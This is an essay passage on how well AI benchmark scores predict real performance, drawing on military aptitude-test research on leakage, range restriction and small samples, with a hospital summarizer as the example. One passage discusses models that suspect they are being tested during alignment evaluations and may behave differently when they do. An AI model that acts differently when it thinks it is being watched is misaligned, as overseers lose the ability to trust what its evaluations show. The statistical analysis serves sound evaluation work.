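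To tell these apart, the hospital can test an older model, whose training ended before the published questions appeared, on both sets. If this model gets 62 percent on the published questions and 60 percent on the new ones, the new questions seem to be about 2 points harder, leaving about 7 points that might be due to leakage. With so few questions, this estimate has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error. The older model is also an imperfect comparison, because questions that are harder for a weak model may not be harder for a strong one. Doctors who haven't seen either set could provide a second comparison.

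Once the hospital sends new questions to a vendor's servers, they may end up in later training data, unless the contract forbids this and the vendor complies. Holding some questions back for the next purchase would be sensible. Keeping questions private also has a drawback, since outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

### Tuning to a leaderboard

The National Research Council noted that military recruiters earned rewards for bringing in high scorers. AI developers also have a reason to want a high place on a public ranking. Even if no test questions have leaked, they can get a high place by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result.

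For example, suppose a developer has 20 variants, each of which would get 80 percent right over an unlimited supply of questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, each variant's score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score a little over 83 percent on average, although it is no better than the rest. The inflation will be smaller if the variants tend to get the same questions wrong. It could be larger if the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to the results, because the model may become tuned to these particular questions.

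The remedy is to choose the variant first and then test it once on questions that weren't used to choose it. Buyers should also ask how many variants the developer tried. A 3-point lead means much less if it is the best of 20 results than if it comes from a single planned run.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Some benchmark questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, or have several defensible answers. If 5 percent of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 95 percent. A score of 98 percent would be a bad sign, because a system with that score must have matched some of the mistakes, perhaps by learning the key.

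Random mistakes in the answer key lower most systems' scores by a similar amount, so they matter little when one system is far ahead. But they matter a lot near the top of the scale, where they can easily outnumber the questions that separate two good systems.

Specialists can find mistakes in the answer key by answering a sample of questions without seeing it. Starting with questions where several strong models give the same answer but the key gives a different one is more efficient. The sample should also include some ordinary questions, because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that the models share with the key. Anyone who corrects the key then needs to rescore every system, including those whose vendors didn't complain.

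### The setup behind a score

The services keep testing conditions for the ASVAB as uniform as they can. The battery has ten separately timed tests, with about 334 questions in three hours. AI systems have no natural equivalent of these standard conditions. A system's score depends on the instructions in the prompt, the tools it can use, how long it can work on each question and how many attempts it gets.

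The number of attempts allowed can by itself greatly change a benchmark score. A system with a 60 percent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt will score about 99 percent if the benchmark gives credit when at least one of five independent attempts succeeds. A night nurse who gets a single summary sees only one attempt, so the 60 percent rate is the relevant one.

The setup can also decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose system A scores 70 percent with a benchmark's standard setup and 95 percent with a setup that its developer adapted for the system. System B scores 80 percent with the standard setup. System A looks worse than system B if both use the standard setup, but better if someone compares its adapted score with system B's standard score.

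System A's score from the standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while its score from the adapted setup is a better guide to what a company could achieve by building software around the model. The hospital needs a score from the setup it would buy, with the same model version, tools and limit on computing cost. If the vendor's setup took ten minutes and several dollars per question, its result may be a poor guide to how well a product performs when it has to produce a summary in seconds.

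### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, which is what they usually do. An aptitude test is meant to measure the maximum. Applicants know they are being tested, the test lasts only a few hours, and most of them want to do well. If some men failed questions on purpose to avoid Vietnam, their scores didn't measure their maximum. The JPM Project's hands-on tests also measured something close to the maximum, since an examiner was watching. The Navy retention figures are closer to a measure of typical behavior, and a high school diploma predicted retention better than the AFQT did.

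An AI system's performance in the field can differ from its benchmark scores if real records are longer and messier than test questions, if the vendor runs a cheaper version of the model in daily use, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The usual human reasons for such a gap, such as boredom on a quiet night shift, don't apply to AI systems.

Suppose a developer runs an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to deceive someone or go beyond its instructions. In 96 percent of the test cases, the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

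This figure wouldn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Interpreting it would also require knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 90 percent of real tasks, suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from work, and test behavior might carry over fairly well. If it did so in 1 percent, the test results would describe its behavior in a situation that users almost never create.

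Because the model suspects a test in 96 percent of cases, there are too few other cases to learn much from comparing its behavior in the two groups. In 500 test cases, there would be only about 20 in which it didn't suspect a test. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 14 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Those 20 cases may also be unusual in other ways, such as being simpler.

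More realistic tests should help. The hospital can take old records in their original format, including scanned letters, and send them through the same software as live requests, at ordinary times and without instructions that mention an evaluation. It can then compare the results with a sample of summaries from real use, checking each summary against the patient's record. Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for a summarizer than for alignment evaluations, because a request to summarize a record looks much the same in a test as in real use. The problem is more serious if the system can also place orders or change records, because the hospital then needs to know what the system does when nothing suggests that its actions are being checked.

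## Allowing for range restriction

Suppose the hospital has sound benchmark scores and a careful count of errors in summaries, but compares only the six best systems on the market. Their scores are within a few points of one another and barely correlate with their errors. The benchmark may still be a good predictor, because the hospital has left out the weak systems, whose low scores and frequent errors would have produced most of the correlation.

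The JPM Project corrected its correlations for range restriction, which occurs when the group studied has a narrower spread of scores than the group the claim is about.

### Why the correlation shrinks

In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) simulated 5,000 people whose test scores correlated .60 with their performance. When they kept only the top half of test scorers, the correlation fell to .398.

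In both groups, an extra point on the test predicted the same average gain in performance, so the test hadn't become any worse. The correlation fell because removing the bottom half reduced only the part of the variation in performance that the test predicts. With a correlation of .60, the test predicts 36 percent of the variation and other things account for 64 percent. Removing the bottom half reduces the variance of the test scores to about 36 percent of what it was, so the predictable part shrinks from .36 to about .13, while the other part stays at .64. The test now predicts .13 out of .77, or 17 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of .41, the square root of .17. The simulated result differs slightly because of chance.

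### The correction formula

If an organization has selected people directly on the test, this formula estimates what the correlation would be in the full group:

R = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation in the selected group, R is the estimated correlation in the full group, and k is the standard deviation of test scores in the full group divided by that in the selected group. If selection has halved the standard deviation, k is 2.

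Karl Pearson published the formula in 1903. Held, Carretta and colleagues (2015), in *Technical Guidance for Conducting ASVAB Validation/Standards Studies in the U.S. Navy*, derive it from two assumptions. One is linearity, which means that average performance rises by the same amount for each extra test point, all the way up the scale. The regression line then has the same slope in both groups. The other is that performance varies around this line by the same amount at every score. Write S for standard deviations in the full group and s for those in the selected group, with x for the test and y for performance. The two assumptions become:

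R × S<sub>y</sub> / S<sub>x</sub> = r × s<sub>y</sub> / s<sub>x</sub>

S<sub>y</sub> × √(1 − R²) = s<sub>y</sub> × √(1 − r²)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels both performance terms and leaves R / √(1 − R²) = k × r / √(1 − r²), which rearranges into the formula. This helps because nobody knows how widely performance would have varied among people who never did the job. In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, the formula raised the correlation from .398 to .577, close to the true .60.

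The services usually select on several tests at once, so they need a multivariate version of the correction. Researchers estimate how much each test contributes to the prediction among the recruits they have, and assume these contributions would be the same in the full population. They then combine the contributions with the tests' spreads and correlations in the full population. The Navy treats every ASVAB test as a selection test in this correction, even those that don't count toward the score for the job.

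### When the assumptions fail

The formula's corrected figure tends to be too low when the regression line is flatter at the extremes than in the middle, and too high when performance varies less among top scorers than among everyone else. Dunbar and Linn describe simulations that combined both conditions, in which the flattening had the larger effect.

In a 1985 Navy study, Booth-Kewley took real data from seven technical schools, removed the low-scoring students, applied the corrections, and compared the results with the correlations for all students who had completed the courses. The corrected figures were generally closer to those correlations than the uncorrected ones, but many were too high. Dunbar and Linn think this may be because the criterion, the number of days a student took to finish, had an unusual distribution.

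Correcting for range restriction also makes an estimate less precise. For a sample of 100 people and a corrected correlation of .50, the standard error is .075 without restriction, .135 when k is 2, and .198 when k is 3. In the last case, researchers would need about 328 more people for the corrected estimate to be as precise as the uncorrected one.

### When the better predictor looks worse

Range restriction can also make researchers choose the wrong test. Dunbar and Linn worked out what happens when an employer selects people on one test and then compares that test with another. In their example, the selection test correlates .50 with performance in the full group, the other test correlates .45, and the two tests correlate .50 with each other.

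| People selected | Selection test | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | .50 | .45 |
| Top 70% | .38 | .37 |
| Top 50% | .33 | .35 |
| Top 30% | .29 | .33 |
| Top 5% | .21 | .30 |

Selection narrows the range of scores on the test used to select people directly, but it narrows the range on another test only as far as the two are related. If the employer takes the top 30 percent on the better test, that test has a correlation of .29 with performance among those hired, and the slightly worse test has a correlation of .33. An employer who trusted those figures would replace the better test with the worse one, and a more selective employer would be more likely to make this mistake.

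AI buyers could easily make this mistake. Suppose most hospitals shortlist systems by their scores on a well-known medical benchmark, and a company then introduces a new benchmark. Among the shortlisted systems, the new benchmark could predict errors better than the old one only because nobody has used it for selection yet. A fair comparison would have to include systems that scored badly on the old benchmark, or correct both correlations for range restriction.

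### The pilot experiment

In a wartime experiment, the Army Air Forces admitted about a thousand applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores, which allows a comparison of restricted and unrestricted correlations in real data. About 40 recruiting boards across the country enlisted the men, who still had to pass the normal physical examination. The boards were told not to reject anyone for a low rating in the flight surgeon's interview, although classification centers disqualified a few men on that basis. The men who went on to preflight school had almost the same average scores as everyone tested, so these losses introduced little bias.

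In this group, 42 percent would normally have failed the initial screening test, the AAF Qualifying Examination. Of 442 men with pilot stanines from 1 to 3, only 16 graduated. Flanagan reports a correlation of .66 between pilot stanine and success in training, and Thorndike reports .64.

Thorndike then looked only at the 136 men who would have qualified under the strict standards at the end of the war, which required a pass on the Qualifying Examination and a pilot stanine of at least 7. The table shows how well the stanine and six individual tests predicted success in each group. Only the first four tests counted toward the stanine.

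| Predictor | All 1,036 men | The 136 who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | .64 | .18 |
| General information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument comprehension | .45 | .27 |
| Mechanical principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger dexterity | .18 | .00 |

If the psychologists had seen only the qualified men, they would probably have discarded the tests of coordination and mechanical principles as useless. They would also have concluded that instrument comprehension alone predicted better than the stanine, the same kind of reversal as in Dunbar and Linn's example. Thorndike pointed out that the individual figures are unstable with only 136 men, but a fall from .64 to .18 is too large to be due to chance alone. Milder selection lowered the correlations much less. When the psychologists excluded only the men who had failed the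 Qualifying Examination, the tests' average correlation with success in early training fell by less than .10.

The experiment also allows a rough test of the formula. The stanine scale has a standard deviation of about 2 by design. If scores had followed the intended distribution, the standard deviation among men with a 7, 8 or 9 would have been about .76, which makes k about 2.6. The formula then raises .18 to about .43. That is much closer to .64 than .18 is, but still well short, and a sample of 136 leaves a wide margin of error.

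Pearson's formula may also give too low a figure because training was graded pass or fail. The psychologists therefore used a type of correlation that treats passing as the result of a continuous underlying skill, and the formula isn't strictly valid for this type. In artificial data with a known validity of .50, its estimates were always too low, by 20 percent in the worst case. It did better in 20 real classes with about 137,000 trainees, where it raised the median correlation from .41 to .52, close to the .50 given by a method designed for pass-fail outcomes.

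Thorndike also worried that selection could change what the criterion measures. No formula can fix this, because a correction treats the criterion as the same in the selected group as in the full one. As entry standards rose, administrators still pressed the schools to fail a fixed share of their students. With few bad pilots left to fail, instructors increasingly had to base their decisions on something other than flying skill. Similarly, doctors who have to rank six good summarizers might fall back on how elegantly each one writes.

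Experiments like this are rare because organizations dislike admitting people they expect to fail. The services nearly repeated this one by accident in the 1970s, when the faulty ASVAB conversion let in many low scorers.

### The dispute over civilian studies

Most civilian employers have never run such an experiment, and since 2022 psychologists have been arguing about whether decades of civilian studies were overcorrected for range restriction. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely cited summary of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Their estimate for tests of general mental ability was .51. A 2022 paper by Paul Sackett and three coauthors reduced it to .31. It also lowered the estimate for work samples from .54 to .33 and for structured interviews from .51 to .42, which left structured interviews ranked highest. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design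 of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists an updated figure of .23 for general mental ability.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to the values of k that reviewers put into it. Reviewers can calculate k only from studies in which applicants took the test before being hired. In many of those studies, the employer had used the scores to decide whom to hire, so k was large. But about 80 percent of the studies in these reviews were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job, and the employer had usually hired those people by some other method. Reviewers still applied the large k to all the studies.

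The other method usually restricts the range of test scores only slightly. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants. Selecting on the test itself reduces the standard deviation of test scores by about 40 percent, while selecting by a method that correlates .50 with the test reduces it by only about 8 percent. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommend no correction when there is no sound basis for estimating k.

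Much of the argument concerns the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests from the US Department of Labor. In 1983 Hunter had no applicant scores, so he pooled workers from many jobs and used the spread of their scores as a substitute. It was about 50 percent larger than the average spread within a job. Sackett, Berry and colleagues describe repeating this analysis on newer data from about 38,000 people in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023). After they allowed for having pooled different jobs, the pooled spread was only 6 percent larger. Two other psychologists, Salgado and Moscoso, had gone back to the reports behind Hunter's older data, and their results imply about 16 percent after the same allowance.

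These differences in k have a large effect on the corrected correlation. An observed correlation of .25 becomes .36 with Hunter's k of 1.5, .29 with a k of 1.16, and .26 with a k of 1.06.

Several psychologists replied that Sackett and his coauthors had gone too far. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that studies of applicants and studies of current workers find similar observed correlations, so range restriction must be similar in both. Sackett and colleagues answered that in many of the applicant studies, employers hadn't used the test for hiring. They cited a 1984 review in which the average correlation for mental ability tests was .34 among current workers, .30 among applicants whose scores played no part in hiring, and .26 among applicants hired partly on their scores. We would expect this order if Sackett and colleagues were right, although the differences are modest.

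Oh, Mendoza and Le pointed out that restriction can be severe even among current workers, for example if the original hiring method was very similar to the test. Sackett and colleagues accept this but think such cases are uncommon. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, calls Sackett and colleagues' conclusions premature and thinks they depend on too many subjective decisions.

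Sackett and his coauthors seem to be right that a k from one kind of study shouldn't be used for another. How severe the restriction was in the older studies is much less certain, because many of them don't report how the employer originally chose its workers. Making no correction amounts to setting k at 1, which underestimates validity wherever there was some restriction. The revised figures mostly concern supervisors' ratings, so they don't show that mental ability tests predict hands-on performance poorly.

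### Why military corrections are on firmer ground

The services rarely have to guess k. Applicants take the ASVAB before the services select anyone, so researchers know the spread of scores before and after selection. They also know that the scores affected who got in. Corrections such as the one that raised the JPM Project's median validity from .26 to .38 therefore have a much better basis than most civilian corrections. Sackett and colleagues themselves say that large restriction is plausible in military studies, because the services selected trainees partly on their AFQT scores.

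Researchers still have to decide which full group they want to know about. For military studies, Dunbar and Linn favored a nationally representative sample of young people who took the ASVAB in 1980, so that every service would correct to the same standard. But this sample includes people whom no service would accept. The table shows approximately how leaving out the bottom fifth of the sample changes the correlation between Marine Corps clerical scores and course grades.

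| Training course | Observed | Corrected to all young people | Corrected to the top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply stock | .47 | .69 | .60 |
| Administrative (first course) | .32 | .56 | .46 |
| Finance records | .20 | .65 | .57 |
| Communications center | .19 | .56 | .47 |

The test looks much less useful for finance clerks than for administrative clerks on the observed figures, but correcting for range restriction reverses the order, because the finance clerks were an unusually select group.

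These corrections can't account for some kinds of selection. For example, a few courses accept only high school graduates, so there is no one without a diploma to compare them with, and no simple correction can show how much a diploma matters. Dunbar and Linn recommend reporting both the observed and the corrected correlation, along with the correction method.

### Comparisons among frontier models

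With AI systems, people often compare only frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available at the time. Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, including small and outdated ones, and 4 points across frontier models. Among the frontier models, the scores correlate .30 with the percentage of summaries that doctors approve without changes. Then k is 15 / 4 = 3.75, and the corrected correlation is

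R = (.30 × 3.75) / √(1 − .09 + .09 × 14.06) = 1.125 / 1.475 = .76

If the assumptions hold, a vendor could accurately describe .76 as the benchmark's estimated validity across all models. But for a hospital that would only consider frontier models, the relevant validity is .30. If it picks two of them at random, the one with the higher benchmark score will do better on the ward about 60 percent of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. For two models picked from the whole range, the figure is about 78 percent.

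One of Sackett's critics, Schoen, objects to these corrections in general because range restriction is part of the real world. Sackett and colleagues reply that an employer needs to know how well a test will work on applicants, who haven't been through selection yet. For a hospital, the right correction depends on which AI systems it is considering. If it is deciding whether a cheap, much weaker model would do, or where to set a minimum score, the wider range is relevant. If it already has a shortlist of frontier models, correcting to the range of all models would exaggerate how much the benchmark can help it choose among them.

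The slope of the regression line is useful for both decisions. If approval rates among frontier models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the slope is .30 × 10 / 4, so each extra benchmark point predicts a gain of .75 percentage points in approval. Models vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. For two frontier models 4 benchmark points apart, the expected difference in approval is only 3 percentage points, and the lower scorer will have the higher approval rate about 41 percent of the time. An old model that scores 40 benchmark points below a frontier model should have an approval rate about 30 percentage points lower, and its approval rate would be higher than the frontier model's only about 1 percent of the time.

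"All models" is also a much vaguer group than a nation's young people. Nobody has a representative sample of AI models, and an analyst can widen the range just by adding more weak ones. With the same observed .30, the choice of reference group produces these results:

| Standard deviation in the reference group | k | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (frontier models only) | 1 | .30 |
| 6 | 1.5 | .43 |
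| 8 | 2 | .53 |
| 15 | 3.75 | .76 |

Anyone who reports a corrected correlation for AI systems should therefore list the models in the reference group. Anyone who reports an uncorrected correlation from a mixed group should list the models in that group too. A benchmark can correlate highly with field performance merely because the study included several models that everyone already knew were bad.

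With few models, a correction this large is also extremely uncertain. If the .30 came from 20 frontier models, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −.16 to .66, and the corrected interval from −.53 to .96. The corrected interval still assumes that the regression line is straight over the whole range. That is a strong assumption, because the lowest-scoring models may be years older and may fail for different reasons, such as being unable to read a long record.

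### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. This also restricts the range, since scores between 96 and 99 percent can't differ by much, but it is harder to correct for than ordinary selection. When the Army Air Forces kept only men with high stanines, a given difference in stanine still represented the same difference in aptitude among those men. But two systems that both score 98 percent on a saturated benchmark may differ greatly on harder records, and no calculation can recover that difference from their scores because the benchmark didn't measure it.

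Range restriction also makes chance a larger share of the remaining differences between scores. On a test of 500 questions, the score of a system with a true accuracy of 97 percent has a standard error of about .76 points. If the observed scores of the frontier models have a standard deviation of 1 point, more than half of their variance could be noise, provided that the models tend to miss different questions. For models spread over 15 points, the noise would hardly matter.

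The formula is also unreliable here. With standard deviations of 15 and 1, k is 15. An observed correlation of .05 would become .60, and one of .10 would become .83. Distinguishing .05 from .10 would take thousands of models, so the corrected figure would be close to meaningless.

A better remedy is to use harder questions, so that the systems' scores spread out again. The questions should be difficult in the same ways as the job. Olympiad mathematics might separate the frontier models very well, but the hospital would learn more from testing them on 80-page records with contradictory notes.

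A correlation can also be low because the systems hardly differ in the field. If all six summarizers omit allergies at about the same rate, a benchmark has almost no difference to predict. The hospital could then choose by price, as long as that rate is low enough. It should check how much the error rates vary before concluding that the benchmark predicts poorly.

### Field data only for deployed systems

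Hospitals collect field data only on systems they use, and they choose those systems based on price, reputation and how well they work with the hospital's records software, as well as benchmark scores. In another of Dunbar and Linn's simulations, selection depended on a third measure that correlated .90 with the test. Keeping only the top half on that measure reduced the correlation between test and performance from .60 to .414. A three-variable formula that included the third measure raised the estimate to .590. The ordinary formula, which treats the test itself as the basis for selection, raised it only to .540.

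The hospital probably can't use the three-variable formula, because it probably has no numerical measure of whatever its purchasing committee relied on. If the committee used another benchmark that correlates strongly with the one under study, the restriction may be almost as severe as if it had used the benchmark under study. If it decided mainly on price, there may be little restriction to correct.

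Selection on performance causes a different problem. Vendors withdraw products that fail, and hospitals cancel contracts after serious errors, so the systems with a long field record are mostly the ones that worked. When Dunbar and Linn kept only the top half on performance, the correlation fell to .412 and the regression line became flatter. An extra benchmark point would then seem to bring less improvement than it does. The ordinary formula is also not appropriate for this kind of selection. Hospitals could reduce the bias by keeping the results of abandoned pilots and canceled contracts in the data.

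The hospital can also run something much like the pilot experiment, at far less risk, by having several weak or outdated models summarize the same set of old patient records as the frontier systems. Doctors would count the errors, and nurses would see none of these summaries. The hospital could then measure how well the benchmark predicts errors over a wide range of scores, without a correction formula. It should still calculate the correlation among the frontier systems separately, because those are the ones it might buy.

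## Estimating the link between benchmark and field from few models

The JPM Project compared 7,093 people in 23 jobs, or about 300 per job. A hospital that wants to know whether a benchmark predicts errors in summaries might find a dozen AI systems to compare. It can collect thousands of summaries from each, but the correlation between benchmark scores and error rates will still be based on 12 pairs of numbers.

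### How much a dozen models can show

If benchmark scores correlate .60 with doctors' approval rates for summaries across 12 independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about .04 to .87. The calculation first converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which is .693 here. The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), or .333 for 12 models. The limits of the interval are the values 1.96 standard errors below and above z, converted back to correlations.

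| Independent cases | 95% interval around a correlation of .60 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −.41 to .95 |
| 12 | .04 to .87 |
| 30 | .31 to .79 |
| 100 | .46 to .71 |
| 300 | .52 to .67 |

A correlation of .60 would show that a test is clearly useful if it came from 300 recruits, but if it came from only 12 models, the benchmark could still be almost worthless or better than any aptitude test the military has used. Checking more summaries from each model makes its approval rate more reliable, but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few models.

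Twelve models are also rarely 12 independent cases. A developer may release three sizes of one model, and other companies may fine-tune a public model and give it a new name. These related models were trained on much of the same data, so they tend to have similar benchmark scores and similar weaknesses on the ward. If the 12 models provide only as much information as six unrelated ones, the interval is as wide as the one in the table's first row.

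Large collections of models have the same problem. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many built from very few pre-trained ones. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 548 entries from another leaderboard, some of which were the same model with a different reasoning setting. Removing entries with too few scores left 421, but only 96 of these, from 89 distinct models, had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study.

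Analysts can allow for ancestry by resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did. They repeatedly drew model families at random, with replacement, and recalculated the correlations each time to see how much they varied. If a high correlation depends on one family, it will fall in the samples that omit that family. The method needs a reasonable number of families, though. Desai and colleagues had 31, but with four families there are only 35 different samples to draw, and the resulting interval would be unreliable.

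### Nearly everything improves with release date

AI models differ largely because some are newer, whereas recruits who take the ASVAB in the same year differ in aptitude for reasons that have little to do with when they were tested. Later models usually score higher on benchmarks and also write better summaries, so the two measures will correlate even if the benchmark has no particular connection with summaries. Anything else that rose steadily over the same years would also correlate with both.

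A partial correlation estimates the relationship between two measures after removing what a third can predict about each. Suppose benchmark scores correlate .75 with approval rates, .85 with release date, and approval rates correlate .80 with release date. The partial correlation is

(.75 − .85 × .80) / √((1 − .85²) × (1 − .80²)) = .07 / .316 = .22

A correlation of .75 therefore falls to .22 among models of the same age. With 12 independent models, the interval around .22 runs from −.44 to .73.

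The trend is strong in Zhu's data on 12 benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone predicted about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. This 14.9-point fall is very uncertain, with an interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points.

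Model size can play the same role. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed 4,395 publicly available models and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. A model's parameter count, a common measure of its size, predicted 47 percent of the variation in that factor. Someone who interpreted this factor as general reasoning ability might have been measuring size.

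Adjusting for release date isn't always right, because newer models really are better and the adjustment removes this improvement along with everything else that changed. A hospital deciding whether to replace a two-year-old system cares about the improvement, so the unadjusted correlation is relevant. For choosing between systems released in the same season, the adjusted correlation is a better guide. The hospital could also study only recent models, but that would leave it with fewer models and introduce range restriction.

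### Which model, which records and which hospitals

"Does the benchmark predict performance?" can mean three different things to a hospital, and each requires a different kind of data.

| Question | What must vary in the data | What counts as the sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Which model writes better summaries? | Models, all given the same records | Independent models |
| Which records will this model summarize well? | Records, all given to one model | Records |
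| At which hospitals will this model work? | Hospitals, all using one model | Hospitals |

The small-sample problem is worst for the first question, at least when the hospital wants a general rule for predicting from benchmark scores which model is better. To choose between two systems, it can skip the benchmark and have both summarize the same 1,000 records. Suppose system A omits an allergy in 30 summaries where system B includes it, and B omits one in 12 where A includes it. The difference is 18, with a standard error of about 6.5, which is good evidence that B is safer on records like these. But this comparison would not help the hospital judge a third system from its benchmark score.

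The second question is the easiest to study because one model can summarize thousands of records. The hospital can check whether omissions are more common in longer records or in those with scanned letters, and could then send records where omissions are more likely to a doctor. A benchmark's overall score can't help identify these records because it is the same for every record. Scores for separate types of question might help if the types match the difficulties in real records.

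For the third question, 10,000 summaries from one hospital count as only one hospital, because a system's performance may depend on how the local staff write notes or which software they use, and data from one hospital can't show how much that matters. An example from industrial maintenance suggests that such differences can be large. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of equipment problems, all in the same format, on which AI agents succeeded 84.1 percent of the time with bearings and 42.7 percent with motors. Rewriting the requests in the vaguer language of real operators reduced success from 80.6 to 48.6 percent.

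A correlation ignores the overall level of performance, so even if scores on bearings ranked systems perfectly for motors, the system a factory bought could still perform far worse on motors than the factory expected.

### Why fitted weights lose accuracy

The hospital might combine several benchmarks into one forecast, choosing the weights that best fit its 12 models. Those weights will reflect chance features of the 12 models as well as any real relationship. With four benchmarks and 12 independent models, the best-fitting weights account for 4/11, or 36 percent, of the variation in approval rates on average, even if the benchmark scores are random numbers. This corresponds to a correlation of .60, yet the same weights would have no predictive value for the next group of models. With 300 recruits, four random tests would account for only 4/299, or about 1 percent, of the variation on average.

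Cross-validation gives a more realistic estimate. The analyst sets some models aside, fits the weights to the others, and predicts the approval rates of the models set aside. The analyst repeats this with a different group each time until every model has a prediction made without using its own approval rate, then compares the predictions with the actual rates.

Setting models aside at random doesn't test a forecast adequately when they have close relatives in the fitting group. If the large version of a model is used for fitting and the small version for testing, the forecast may succeed because the two are related. Gevers and Daelemans therefore fitted their forecasts to five model families and predicted the sixth, repeating this for each family. Their baseline forecasts used model size and scores on tests of grammar, science and mathematics. Adding commonsense scores helped most consistently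 with two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether events in a story are physically possible. Removing or rewording ambiguous or flawed questions in the commonsense benchmarks did not substantially improve prediction.

Every step that uses the data has to happen inside the cross-validation. If the hospital uses all 12 models to pick the three benchmarks that correlate best with approval before it sets any models aside, the models it then tries to predict have already influenced the forecast. Zhu therefore recalculated the factors each time using only the fitting group.

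Even good cross-validation can be too optimistic for buyers, who usually want to predict how models newer and stronger than any in the data will perform. Kearns ran a similar test on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For each set, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 sets, fitted the weights to the lowest 80 percent of scores on that set, and then predicted the highest 20 percent. All three methods did worse on this test.

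| Basis of the forecast | Average squared error, lowest 80% | Average squared error, highest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's capability model | .86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components of the other scores | .91 | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

In Kearns's capability model, an AI system's size influences several underlying abilities. Its score on each test depends on these abilities and on an error term for the quirks of that test. The other established approach uses principal components, combinations of scores that capture as much of the total variation as possible, including the quirks. Kearns expected that abilities would carry over better to new tasks if they were estimated without the quirks.

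The averages favor the capability model, but not convincingly. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, and the difference between the averages, 1.16 and 1.47, was far from statistically significant (p = .64). About 70 percent of that difference comes from one set of questions on working out when someone could have been free to do something. Without that set, the averages are .89 and .99. Kearns's criterion was also a set of test questions from the same collection, so the result is little evidence of how well the model predicts work outside it.

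*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for testing on held-out data. The test data must be independent of the model, be a random sample from one fixed source, and be plentiful enough. If all three hold, the score is a good estimate of how the model would do on more data from that source. Any further conclusion needs its own assumptions. For example, officials who use a weather benchmark to choose a forecasting system would have to assume that the benchmark's scores reflect the consequences of the decisions they will make. For a model that summarizes hospital records, the condition of one fixed source will probably fail first, because the records change when the hospital adopts new software or opens a new ward.

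With a dozen models, the hospital should probably not fit benchmark weights. It could choose in advance one benchmark whose tasks resemble its own, or take a simple average of a few benchmarks.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Field results are harder to get than benchmark scores, so most studies of prediction use one benchmark to predict another. They find that a few scores can predict many of the others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23 percent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Where enough scores were available to check, two underlying factors explained over 90 percent of the variation among models.

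They then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Using a model's results on five benchmarks, they predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using five of each model's results and otherwise only data from before its release. The median error was 4.8 points, which is good for a forecast about a new model. But leading systems often differ by less than that, so such a forecast may not show which of two is ahead, even on a benchmark.

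A vendor's table of 40 high scores is therefore much weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be. If two numbers largely determine the table, most of its rows add little to the others. The hospital would learn more from one test that the vendor's existing scores can't predict, provided the test resembles the job.

Benchmarks based on paid work might be such tests. Zhu examined four of them, including GDPval, alongside eight tests of subjects such as science, coding and following instructions. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before analyzing the data, then tested in two ways whether the four measure something distinct.

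In the structural test, the work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Under the rule Zhu had chosen, a factor counts only if it accounts for more variance than a factor from random data of the same size would, and only the first factor did.

Zhu tested whether several factors predict a work benchmark better than a single general score does. He left out each benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11. A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the work benchmarks, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best. The single score predicted better when the methods were based on decision trees.

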